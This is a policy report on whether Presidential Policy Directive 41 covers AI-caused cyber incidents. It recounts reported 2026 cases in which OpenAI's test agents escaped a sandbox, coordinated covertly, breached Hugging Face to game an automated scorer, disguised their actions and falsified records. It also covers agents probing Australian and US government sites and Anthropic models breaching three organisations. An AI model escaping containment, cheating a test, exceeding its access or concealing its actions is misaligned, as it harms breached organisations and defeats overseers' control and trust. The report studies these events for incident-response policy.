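# PPD-41's threat, asset and intelligence response lines when an AI crisis has no threat actor

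## What is PPD-41, and how does it divide the work?

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) governs how US federal agencies work together after a serious cyber incident. President Barack Obama signed it on 26 July 2016 under the title "United States Cyber Incident Coordination", with an annex on the coordinating bodies. It divides the federal response into three "lines of effort" that run at the same time. Threat response means finding out what or who is behind the incident and disrupting it. The Justice Department leads this work through the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Asset response helps the organisations whose systems have suffered. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads it, today through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Intelligence support provides a wider picture of the threat, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence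 (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

PPD-41 usually applies to incidents with a threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that intentionally causes or attempts a harmful cyber operation. Artificial intelligence (AI) has now produced incidents without one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it and usually also runs it. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions by itself. A model-caused incident is one that an AI model's own behaviour triggers, without any person intending the harmful act. One example is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, an article for the trade outlet CyberScoop, reported OpenAI's own account of how its agents collaborated to breach Hugging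 Face. How much PPD-41 can offer after such an incident depends on which of its tasks require a threat actor and which require only a damaged system.

### Why the White House issued it

PPD-41 was issued in 2016 partly to clarify who in the federal government handles cyber incidents. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said that people often asked him who in the government was responsible for cybersecurity and whom they should contact in an incident, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS Secretary Johnson issues statement on PPD-41*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) says that companies had also asked for clarity about federal roles. It adds that officials had concluded, from increasingly serious incidents and from their experience of counterterrorism and disaster response, that the largest incidents needed a more structured approach.

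The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) begins by describing networks as vulnerable to "malicious activity, malfunction, human error, and acts of nature". Much of the later wording focuses on malicious activity alone. The first principle concerns protecting the nation from "malicious cyber activity", and the intelligence line includes the ability to degrade "adversary threat capabilities". Both the broad and the narrow focus matter for AI, and the text does not reconcile them.

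PPD-41's principles cover any cyber incident, roughly an event on or through a computer network that endangers systems or the information on them. Its provisions for lead agencies and coordinating bodies apply only to a *significant* cyber incident, one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. To make that judgement less arbitrary, the administration released a severity scale from zero to five and treated level three and above as significant. The levels are based on an incident's potential effects on the country, but the White House said officials would be grading credible reports of a cyber threat, "observed malicious cyber activity", or both, which again largely assumes an attacker.

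Five principles guide the response. Under *shared responsibility*, individuals, companies and government all have a part in protecting the country and managing the consequences of an incident. *Risk-based response* means that the scale of federal action depends on an assessment of the risks to the organisation and the nation. *Respecting affected entities* (the organisations whose systems or operations an incident harms) means that federal responders must safeguard the details of the incident and generally defer to the affected entity on telling other companies and the public. *Unity of governmental effort* includes a rule that the first agency to learn of an incident must rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. Under *enabling restoration and recovery*, investigators must weigh their own needs against the victim's need to return to normal operations.

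PPD-41's deference to affected entities works well when the victim knows the most about the incident. That may not be the case when a model caused it, because the developer has much of the relevant information (what the model was doing, what instructions it had, whether other copies are still running), and the developer's own systems may be unharmed.

### The lines of effort and their leads

The lines run concurrently, so neither helping the victim nor investigating the incident has to wait for the other to finish. There is a fourth line when the affected entity is a federal agency.

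| Line of effort | Purpose | Lead under the 2016 text | Acting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigate and attribute the incident; disrupt its source | Department of Justice | FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force |
| Asset response | Help affected entities protect and restore their systems; find others at risk | Department of Homeland Security | National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center (NCCIC) |
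| Intelligence support | Build awareness of threats, analyse trends, find gaps in knowledge | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center |
| Affected agency's own response | Keep the agency running and manage the effects on customers and staff | The affected federal agency | (none named) |

An undated DHS information sheet explains the difference between threat response and asset response by comparing a cyber incident to an arson, where firefighters and police are needed at the same time. Asset response is like the firefighters, who put out the fire, keep it from spreading to other buildings, determine how it started and advise the owner on preventing the next one. Threat response is like the police, whose job is to find the perpetrator and bring them to justice. The comparison leaves out intelligence support, perhaps because the Cyber Threat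 Intelligence Integration Center works for the government side and has no dealings with the affected entity.

An earlier version of the analogy is looser. In a message dated the day Obama signed the directive, the DHS officials Phyllis Schneck and Andy Ozment wrote of fires in general, with the police present "if the fire is suspicious". Neither text has legal force, but the earlier wording allows for a fire that nobody set. Firefighters would still do all their work in that case, including finding the cause, and the police would have reason to attend only until somebody ruled out arson.

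The analogy simplifies PPD-41. Investigators can do some threat response tasks without a suspect, such as collecting evidence and identifying other affected entities. The directive also has no rule under which the Justice Department hands over the threat response line once an incident turns out to be an accident.

Justice is the only one of the three lead agencies for which PPD-41 gives a reason, which is that significant incidents will often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor" or "some other national security nexus". Relying on a possibility makes sense, because nobody can rule out a foreign government in the first hours of an intrusion. It also means that Justice leads from the start of a model-caused incident, before anyone knows that a model caused it. If investigators later establish that no state or person meant any harm, the first half of the reason no longer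 applies. The second half might still apply, because a frontier model acting outside its developer's control could plausibly have a national security nexus of its own, but PPD-41 doesn't define that phrase.

The fourth line covers what any organisation has to do for itself in a crisis: keep operations going, absorb financial losses, protect privacy, manage liability, meet disclosure duties, and answer employees, journalists and Congress. An affected federal agency has primary responsibility for this work. When a private company is affected, the federal government "typically will not play a role" in this line, but it stays informed. The relevant sector-specific agency, the department that deals with a given industry, will generally coordinate federal efforts to understand how the incident could affect privately owned critical infrastructure.

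The usual division does not apply to two sets of networks. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on the Defense Department's information network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies' networks. Who leads the response can therefore depend on where an incident happens, regardless of its cause.

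### The Cyber Response Group and the Cyber UCG

Coordination takes place at three levels. The Cyber Response Group handles policy at the top level. It is a standing committee under the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security and foreign policy. Under the annex, the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" chairs the group. Its regular participants come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the main intelligence and investigative bodies. The group receives updates on significant incidents, settles disputes from the lower levels, considers response options, and develops a communications strategy. When a question needs higher authority, it makes a recommendation to the NSC's Deputies Committee.

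The Cyber Unified Coordination Group, or Cyber UCG, coordinates the response at the operational level. It is a temporary body formed for one significant incident or a set of related incidents. The NSC's Principals Committee, its Deputies Committee or the Cyber Response Group can order one to form, and two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group can request one. A Cyber UCG must form when a significant incident affects infrastructure operators on the Secretary of Homeland Security's list of those where a cyber incident could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects. None of these triggers refers to an attacker, so agencies can convene a Cyber UCG for a model-caused incident on the same terms as for any other, provided it counts as a significant cyber incident.

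The group's core members are the lead agencies for the three lines. Sector-specific agencies join when an incident affects, or is likely to affect, their industries, such as the Treasury for financial services or the Department of Energy for power. The annex's list assigns information technology to Homeland Security and has no separate entry for AI. State and local governments, foreign counterparts, nongovernmental organisations and private companies may also take part if the incident requires it, so a developer could be included. The group plans the response, shares information among its members and keeps public statements consistent. If the incident also has physical effects, such as a power failure, the group combines with the body managing those effects.

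At the field level, representatives of the threat and asset leads coordinate with each other and with the affected entity, sometimes from its premises.

A Cyber UCG dissolves when agencies no longer need their enhanced coordination procedures (the surge arrangements they adopt when an incident exceeds their normal capacity), or when the remaining work no longer requires the powers or resources of more than one agency. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days, and agencies are to amend their own plans in response. This review is the directive's means of learning from an unfamiliar kind of incident, but it happens only if a Cyber UCG was formed.

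A lead agency coordinates the agencies working on its line, keeps the other participants and the affected entity informed, and recommends extra resources to the Cyber Response Group. It does not command the other agencies. According to the White House, the Cyber UCG is "not to alter agency authorities or leadership, oversight, or command responsibilities", and each department keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. Under the annex, for example, if an incident has knocked out a system on which several federal agencies depend, the leads for threat and asset response and the Office of Management and Budget together recommend in writing whether to restart it, but the agency that owns the system decides.

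PPD-41 gives agencies no power to command private companies. An agency that wanted to make a developer switch off a model would have to find that power in some other law.

### The SolarWinds case

The best-documented use of the scheme came in December 2020, after a compromise of Orion, network-management software from the company SolarWinds, reached federal networks. The FBI, CISA and ODNI announced in their *Joint Statement* that they had formed a Cyber UCG under PPD-41. Marañon (2020) dates the announcement to 16 December in *Document*, a note for the Lawfare Institute.

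Each agency described its work in the directive's terms. The FBI, leading threat response, was gathering intelligence "to attribute, pursue, and disrupt the responsible threat actors" and was in touch with known and suspected victims. CISA, leading asset response, had ordered federal civilian agencies to immediately disconnect or power down the affected Orion products, and was offering technical help to others on request. ODNI was organizing the intelligence agencies' resources and sharing information across the government.

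CISA's order shows that the power to make anyone disconnect a system in such a response comes from outside the Cyber UCG, which helps the agencies coordinate. The order was an emergency directive, which CISA can issue to civilian agencies under federal information-security law. It did not bind companies running the same software, which received advice instead.

On 5 January 2021 the group published another statement, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement* (2021), which lists the National Security Agency (NSA) as a supporting member and describes the actor as "likely Russian in origin". It says that the NSC staff set up the group on behalf of President Trump, whereas the agencies had said in December that they formed it themselves; PPD-41 allows either. The group was therefore at work for nearly three weeks before the government publicly named even a probable culprit. This is encouraging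 for an incident of unknown origin, but it is a limited precedent for one caused by a model, because the agencies had referred to "threat actors" from the first day and turned out to be right.

### From 2016 to December 2026

Some of the agency names in the 2016 text are out of date. In November 2018 Congress turned Homeland Security's National Protection and Programs Directorate, which the annex lists among the participants in the Cyber Response Group, into CISA, a separate agency within the department. The NCCIC, the centre that PPD-41 names for asset response, moved into CISA. CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) names CISA, rather than the NCCIC, as the lead for asset response.

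That draft updates the directive's main companion document, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The annex gave Homeland Security 180 days to produce the plan, which would explain in more detail how agencies, states and companies work together. CISA's *NCIRP Background* dates the plan to December 2016, and Intelligence Community News' *DHS Secretary Johnson releases statement on National Cyber Incident Response Plan* records that Johnson announced its release on 18 January 2017. The 2023 national cybersecurity strategy called for a new edition, and CISA released the draft for public comment in December 2024.

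The draft keeps PPD-41's definitions and division of labour, but some of its activities begin at severity level two, one step below "significant". It also separates a detection phase, in which agencies validate a report and judge its severity, from a response phase. The earlier start could be useful for a model-caused incident, because the first signs may look minor or ambiguous. However, the response phase includes work to attribute the incident and "hold the perpetrators accountable", so the draft still assumes an attacker. The plan covers only the cyber side of an incident, leaving physical consequences to other arrangements, and it is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. Comments closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, which in August 2025 still offered the update only as a draft.

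In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that the administration planned to re-examine PPD-41 and two other policies, one on cyber operations and one on critical infrastructure. Its four anonymous sources cautioned that some of the plans might change. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office in charge of carrying out the plans, declined to comment.

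Little followed in public. The White House released its cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, but the action plan meant to accompany it did not appear to have come out at the same time, the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). In June President Trump signed a memorandum on the security of national security systems. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* lists two older directives that the memorandum rescinded, and PPD-41 is not one of them. A memorandum of 12 August covers disrupting cybercrime groups abroad with the help of vetted private companies, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

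The leadership of the office responsible for the review changed in November. Kirsten Davies, until then chief information officer at the Defense Department, was to succeed Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director, Hindustan Times reported in *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Late that month, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. The effort is so broad that it could well extend to the rules on incident coordination.

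No replacement for PPD-41 is publicly known as of 4 December 2026. This is weaker than official confirmation that the directive stands unchanged, particularly because some presidential cyber policy is classified, including the policy on cyber operations that was up for review alongside PPD-41. Based on the public record, though, federal agencies would still use the July 2016 division of labour in the next significant cyber incident, whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

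## What happened in 2026 when AI agents entered other organisations' systems without permission?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack the company. Over the next two months it emerged that agents had also entered an Australian government health portal, interacted with US federal websites in unexpected ways, and breached three organisations during tests at Anthropic, another AI developer. The Hugging Face case has by far the most evidence, because both companies, a team of outside researchers and several news organisations have published accounts. The evidence for the other cases comes mainly from the developers' statements and press reports.

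### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is commercially available, and an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The internal model accounted for most of the activity. Agents got around the sandbox's controls and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service.

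The agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after they were first able to run commands on one component. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents also used accounts on other companies' services. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services, one used as a relay and another as storage.

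OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and they were supposed to have no contact with each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a staff member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

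METR traced the attack to the agents' efforts to cheat on the test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test's design, so they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that the main motive for attacking Hugging Face was apparently to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the solutions themselves. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, not engaging in the espionage or extortion that investigators would normally suspect.

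METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so the intrusion was not simply an accident. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) similarly describes the agent's exploitation of Hugging Face as deliberate, but says OpenAI's instructions did not include attacking the company. The case still has no threat actor because no *person* intended the harm.

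### How the two companies found out

OpenAI had warnings well before July. The first relevant behaviour occurred on 8 May, according to its technical report. Later that month an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents then overloaded an internal software service, which failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some changes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later.

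Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. Most of the early activity took place on OpenAI's own systems, so other organisations had little chance of noticing it. The exceptions were a few occasions in May when agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found in public. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the most substantial of these, on 26 May, was connected to the July intrusion.

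Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, with the help of AI-based monitoring, and announced it on 16 July. By then it had closed the agents' way in, removed them from its systems and rebuilt the affected machines. It knew that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model was behind it. It wrote of an "attacker" using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but both guesses were wrong. Hugging Face is technically sophisticated and had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from, yet it took the incident for an attack by a person with an AI tool.

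The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal infrastructure, in activity that was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach, and said that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and it went public on 21 July.

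No one established whose models were responsible until four days after Hugging Face's announcement, a week after the intrusion ended. It is hard to say how long this would have taken without the alert of 19 July. Hugging Face had its own clue, the server name, but it seems to have become useful only when the companies compared their findings.

The published accounts disagree on some points. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* dates the first communication between the companies to around 20 July, three days later than OpenAI does. Both dates could be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's first description of how the agents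 got in differed materially from Hugging Face's. OpenAI's August report is much closer to Hugging Face's version, so a federal responder who relied on OpenAI's first description would have started with an incomplete account.

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but it could not switch off the models. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model involved. It then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, 16 days after the intrusion ended. There is no sign that these remaining copies were attacking anyone, but outsiders had no way to check.

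### What the outside review covered

METR and Redwood's access was unusual for an outside review of an AI developer, but it was narrow. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.) The review's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

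The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' own report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. It also acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it was conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in.

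This makes the review good evidence on how the agents behaved and why, but not on why OpenAI took a week to discover its part in the intrusion or whether its containment measures worked. Public information on those two questions comes mainly from OpenAI's own statements, supplemented by Hugging Face and by Reuters' largely anonymous sources.

The volume of material was also a problem. METR had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. Agents had also researched ways to disguise what they were doing, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated. Federal investigators would face the same problems, probably without METR's familiarity with the models.

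### The federal reaction to Hugging Face

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Reuters' sources said the FBI learned of it before OpenAI realised its agent was responsible. The FBI declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether it opened an investigation. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Whether a crime requires such intent is a separate legal question. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

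Less is on record about contact between OpenAI and the government. OpenAI's description of its initial response lists outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and the maker of the software that the agents had exploited, but no government agency. OpenAI may have told one without listing it.

Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, warned that companies unable to respond to AI-driven threats at machine speed should not sell to the government, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Otto reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI in early August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena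 on 24 August.

Waterman's warning was about what the government should buy, and the inquiries were meant to establish what OpenAI had done. Neither was incident response in PPD-41's sense. The companies had contained the intrusion before the letters and subpoenas went out.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's national healthcare database. The agent had entered a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* calls this the first known case of AI hacking a government network. It happened in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI told CNN that it learned of the hack only in August.

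Transluce, an AI research lab that was not involved in the tests, reported in the same month that it had detected misbehaving agents as far back as March. Their targets included a library at the University of New Mexico and the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, but those attempts failed. Targets may not notice failed attempts, which could be why some of this activity came to light through researchers.

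CNN's account of the Medicare case does not mention any US agency being involved. The incident affected a foreign government, but an American company, OpenAI, controlled the model. Australian responders could secure the portal, but they would have needed help from OpenAI or the US government to learn what the agent had been doing and make sure it had stopped.

### The US government websites

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The New York Times had first reported the activity, which Transluce's researchers attributed to OpenAI's agents. The evidence differs between the three agencies involved.

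OpenAI said its agents used login credentials they had found online to access already public data at the Census Bureau. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they accessed public information on two websites and shared some of it on another site. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to the agency's systems. According to The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites*, an SEC spokesperson confirmed that the agents had not accessed non-public information.

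The Education Department case is potentially more serious, but the account of it comes from Transluce, whose researchers said agents had tried and failed to break into the department's website to gather data from its civil rights office. OpenAI was still investigating this when it confirmed the other two cases. Neither the Education Department nor the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, immediately answered journalists' questions.

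OpenAI said it had notified the agencies, but press reports do not give the dates of the notices. The agents' activity dated from the summer, so the agencies may have learned of it weeks later. It is not publicly known whether any of the three then alerted other agencies, as PPD-41 requires, or what part CISA played.

The harm appears to have been small, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe the company had seen. The incidents involving government websites matter more as a warning than for the harm they did. DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had already said in August that government systems could face unintended intrusions by AI agents. In interviews Nextgov/FCW published that month, a security company executive put the odds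 of a federal incident comparable to Hugging Face at seven in ten. That is a guess from someone who sells security products, but agents may already have been probing government websites when she made it.

Most interviewees did not think autonomous agents had made the government's existing defences obsolete. The agents at Hugging Face had used familiar methods, and the difference was mainly their speed and scale. If that is right, a victim needs much the same practical help whether or not there is a threat actor.

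### Anthropic's test breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use. A harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

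These facts come from Anthropic. It is unclear whether the three organisations had noticed anything before the company disclosed the breaches, and there is no documented reaction from a federal agency to this specific case. CNN also lists Google and Meta among the developers that have reported agents going rogue, so an arrangement between the government and OpenAI alone would cover only part of the problem.

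### Was PPD-41 used?

None of these accounts contains evidence that the government formed a Cyber UCG or invoked PPD-41 in any of the four cases, though agencies may have coordinated privately. Agencies did announce the group they formed for SolarWinds, as Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack* reported. Their silence in 2026 is only a weak reason to doubt that a similar group existed, because SolarWinds was a suspected foreign operation against federal networks, which gave them more reason to reassure the public.

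If no Cyber UCG formed, PPD-41's review requirement never applied. The most detailed published reviews of the Hugging Face case are one by OpenAI and one by researchers it invited.

The clearest federal action was preventive. In October, agencies led by CISA and the NSA published guidance urging developers to strengthen their sandboxes and stop models from escaping, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. He described the guidance, which is voluntary, as the government's most detailed on securing the environments where developers test models.

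The agencies have been more specific about AI agents that people use in attacks. The FBI issued a warning about one such tool on 13 November. On 30 November CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which malicious actors used agentic tools against federal agencies and other organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA gave no number and did not name the agencies affected. These incidents have a threat actor, so they fit PPD-41. But a victim may be unable to tell at first whether a person is directing the agent, as Hugging Face found, so CISA and the FBI could well be called to a model-caused incident on the assumption that somebody is behind it.

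The table sets out who did what in each case, as far as the public record shows.

| Case | Who detected it | Who identified the source | Who stopped it | US agency on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with matching evidence from Hugging Face | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI shut down the models | FBI alerted, according to Reuters' sources; it declined to comment |
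| Australian Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI became aware in August | Unclear | None known |
| SEC and Census Bureau, summer | Transluce and OpenAI; unclear who was first | Transluce and OpenAI | Unclear | SEC confirmed that agents accessed no non-public information |
| Education Department, summer | Transluce | Transluce; OpenAI still investigating in late September | The attempt failed | No immediate comment from the department |
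| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests, from April | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | None known |

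## Does a model's own behaviour count as a cyber incident, and must anyone report it?

A model's behaviour can count as a cyber incident under PPD-41 because the definition depends on what happens to a computer system, not on anyone's intentions. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network therefore causes a cyber incident, just as a human intruder would. Behaviour that leaves computer systems intact is harder to fit within the definition, and a model that gives dangerous advice to millions of people probably falls outside the directive. PPD-41 doesn't require companies to report anything, and the laws that require reporting, or soon will, each cover only some of these cases.

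### What the definition requires

The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the full text of PPD-41, defines a cyber incident as an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network". The event must "actually or imminently" jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, communications systems, networks, computer-controlled infrastructure, or the information on any of them.

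An "event" need not be caused by a person, and "imminently" covers near misses. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), CISA used settled definitions of the three protected properties from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. Confidentiality means keeping information within authorised limits on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding it against improper modification or destruction. Availability means people can reliably reach and use it when they need to. A system can lose any of these through an attack, a bug or an employee's mistake.

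PPD-41 also does not require the person or program that caused the event to have lacked permission. The U.S. Code (2024), by contrast, defines an "incident" as an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". PPD-41 does not require the damaged system to belong to somebody else, either. Both omissions matter when a model damages its developer's network while running there with permission.

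Only one clause in the definition comes close to assuming an attacker. A cyber incident "may include" a vulnerability that "could be exploited by a threat source". PPD-41 does not define "threat source", and the term is broad enough to cover an AI agent that finds the vulnerability. In any case, the clause widens the definition to include vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet, and adds no condition to the definition's main sentence.

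The preamble supports this reading because it lists malfunction and human error beside malicious activity. It is only an introduction, and one could object that the principles soon narrow the subject to "malicious cyber activity". But that wording also supports the reading, since the drafters used "malicious" there and left it out of the definition.

### Where an attacker comes in

PPD-41 uses adversary language when it lists the tasks of threat response and intelligence support, such as attribution and degrading an adversary's capabilities, and when it explains why the Justice Department leads threat response. The asset response tasks contain no similar language.

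These passages assign responsibilities after an incident but do not narrow the definition of one. In responding to "any cyber incident", federal agencies "shall undertake" all three lines of effort, with no exception for accidents. An event that meets the definition therefore requires all three, even if some of the tasks turn out to have nothing to act on.

### Five test cases

The clearest case is an agent that breaks into an outside company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Hugging Face lost the confidentiality of its data and, for a time, sole control of its machines. This was a cyber incident, even though the agents were trying to cheat on a test. It is less certain whether failed attempts count. Hindustan Times reported that the Education Department's reviews found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases. An attempt that never came close to succeeding did not "imminently"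 jeopardise anything, but one that failed only because a defender noticed it in time probably did.

An agent does not usually cause a cyber incident by taking public data from a government site in a way the site's rules forbid. Reading public information cannot breach its confidentiality, and PPD-41 does not protect a website's terms of use. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, said that OpenAI's agents had used "an array of gray-area tactics" on government sites and had sometimes violated explicit usage policies. OpenAI says none of these incidents was a breach. That seems right for the SEC, where the information was public.

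The Census Bureau case is less clear because the agents logged in with credentials they had found. The data were public, but credentials that work for anyone who finds them suggest a weakness in security procedures or internal controls. The vulnerability clause would let agencies treat that weakness as a cyber incident regardless of what the agents read. Such cases could also qualify through loss of availability, if enough agents queried a site at once to make it unusable for everyone else.

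Suppose next that a model copies its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, to servers its developer does not control. The weights are information on the developer's systems. If the developer keeps them private, copying them out breaches their confidentiality, and the developer becomes an affected entity because of its own model. This is a cyber incident even if the model rented the new server through an ordinary cloud account and the host would see only a paying customer. If the model broke into the server instead, the host is also an affected entity.

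If the model is open-weight, an unsupervised copy running on rented servers is not in itself a cyber incident. Anyone may download the weights, so copying them breaches no confidentiality, and the copy jeopardises no system until it does something else. PPD-41 would apply from the start only if the weights were private, even though the copy could be just as hard to find and switch off in either case.

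Whether a model's misbehaviour inside its developer's own network counts as a cyber incident depends on what the model does. Sabotage counts because altering code, deleting records or knocking out a service jeopardises integrity or availability, and PPD-41 has no exemption for systems whose owner also runs the model. The agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service in early July was an incident of this kind.

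PPD-41 would not apply to deception alone. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's review found signs that some systems had concealed their errors, made up data or put files on the open internet without authorisation. Putting private files online breaches confidentiality, and false data jeopardise integrity if the model writes them into records that people or other programs rely on. A model that merely conceals a mistake from its supervisors damages no system, although a safety researcher might find this behaviour the most worrying of the three.

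The hardest case is a model that suddenly shows a dangerous capability, or gives harmful output at scale, without compromising any computer. Testers might discover that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or a popular chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine to thousands of people. On a plain reading, neither is a cyber incident, because the computers all work and nobody has stolen or altered data.

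A model's new ability to break into computers is not an event on a network, and the danger is hardly imminent while the model is in a secure test environment. Once the developer has released the model, there is a stronger argument that it "imminently" jeopardises most networks and so counts as a cyber incident.

The vulnerability clause offers a better argument. A flaw that lets users get around a model's safeguards is arguably a vulnerability in an information system or its internal controls, and a threat source could exploit it. Read literally, the clause covers such a flaw even if its only consequence is a recipe for poison. That has little to do with computer security, so it is more natural to limit the clause to vulnerabilities that endanger the three protected properties. Still, "may include" leaves officials some discretion, and an administration that wanted to use PPD-41 after a widespread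 failure of safeguards would have some text to rely on. It would have no such text if a model were dangerous without any flaw in its safeguards.

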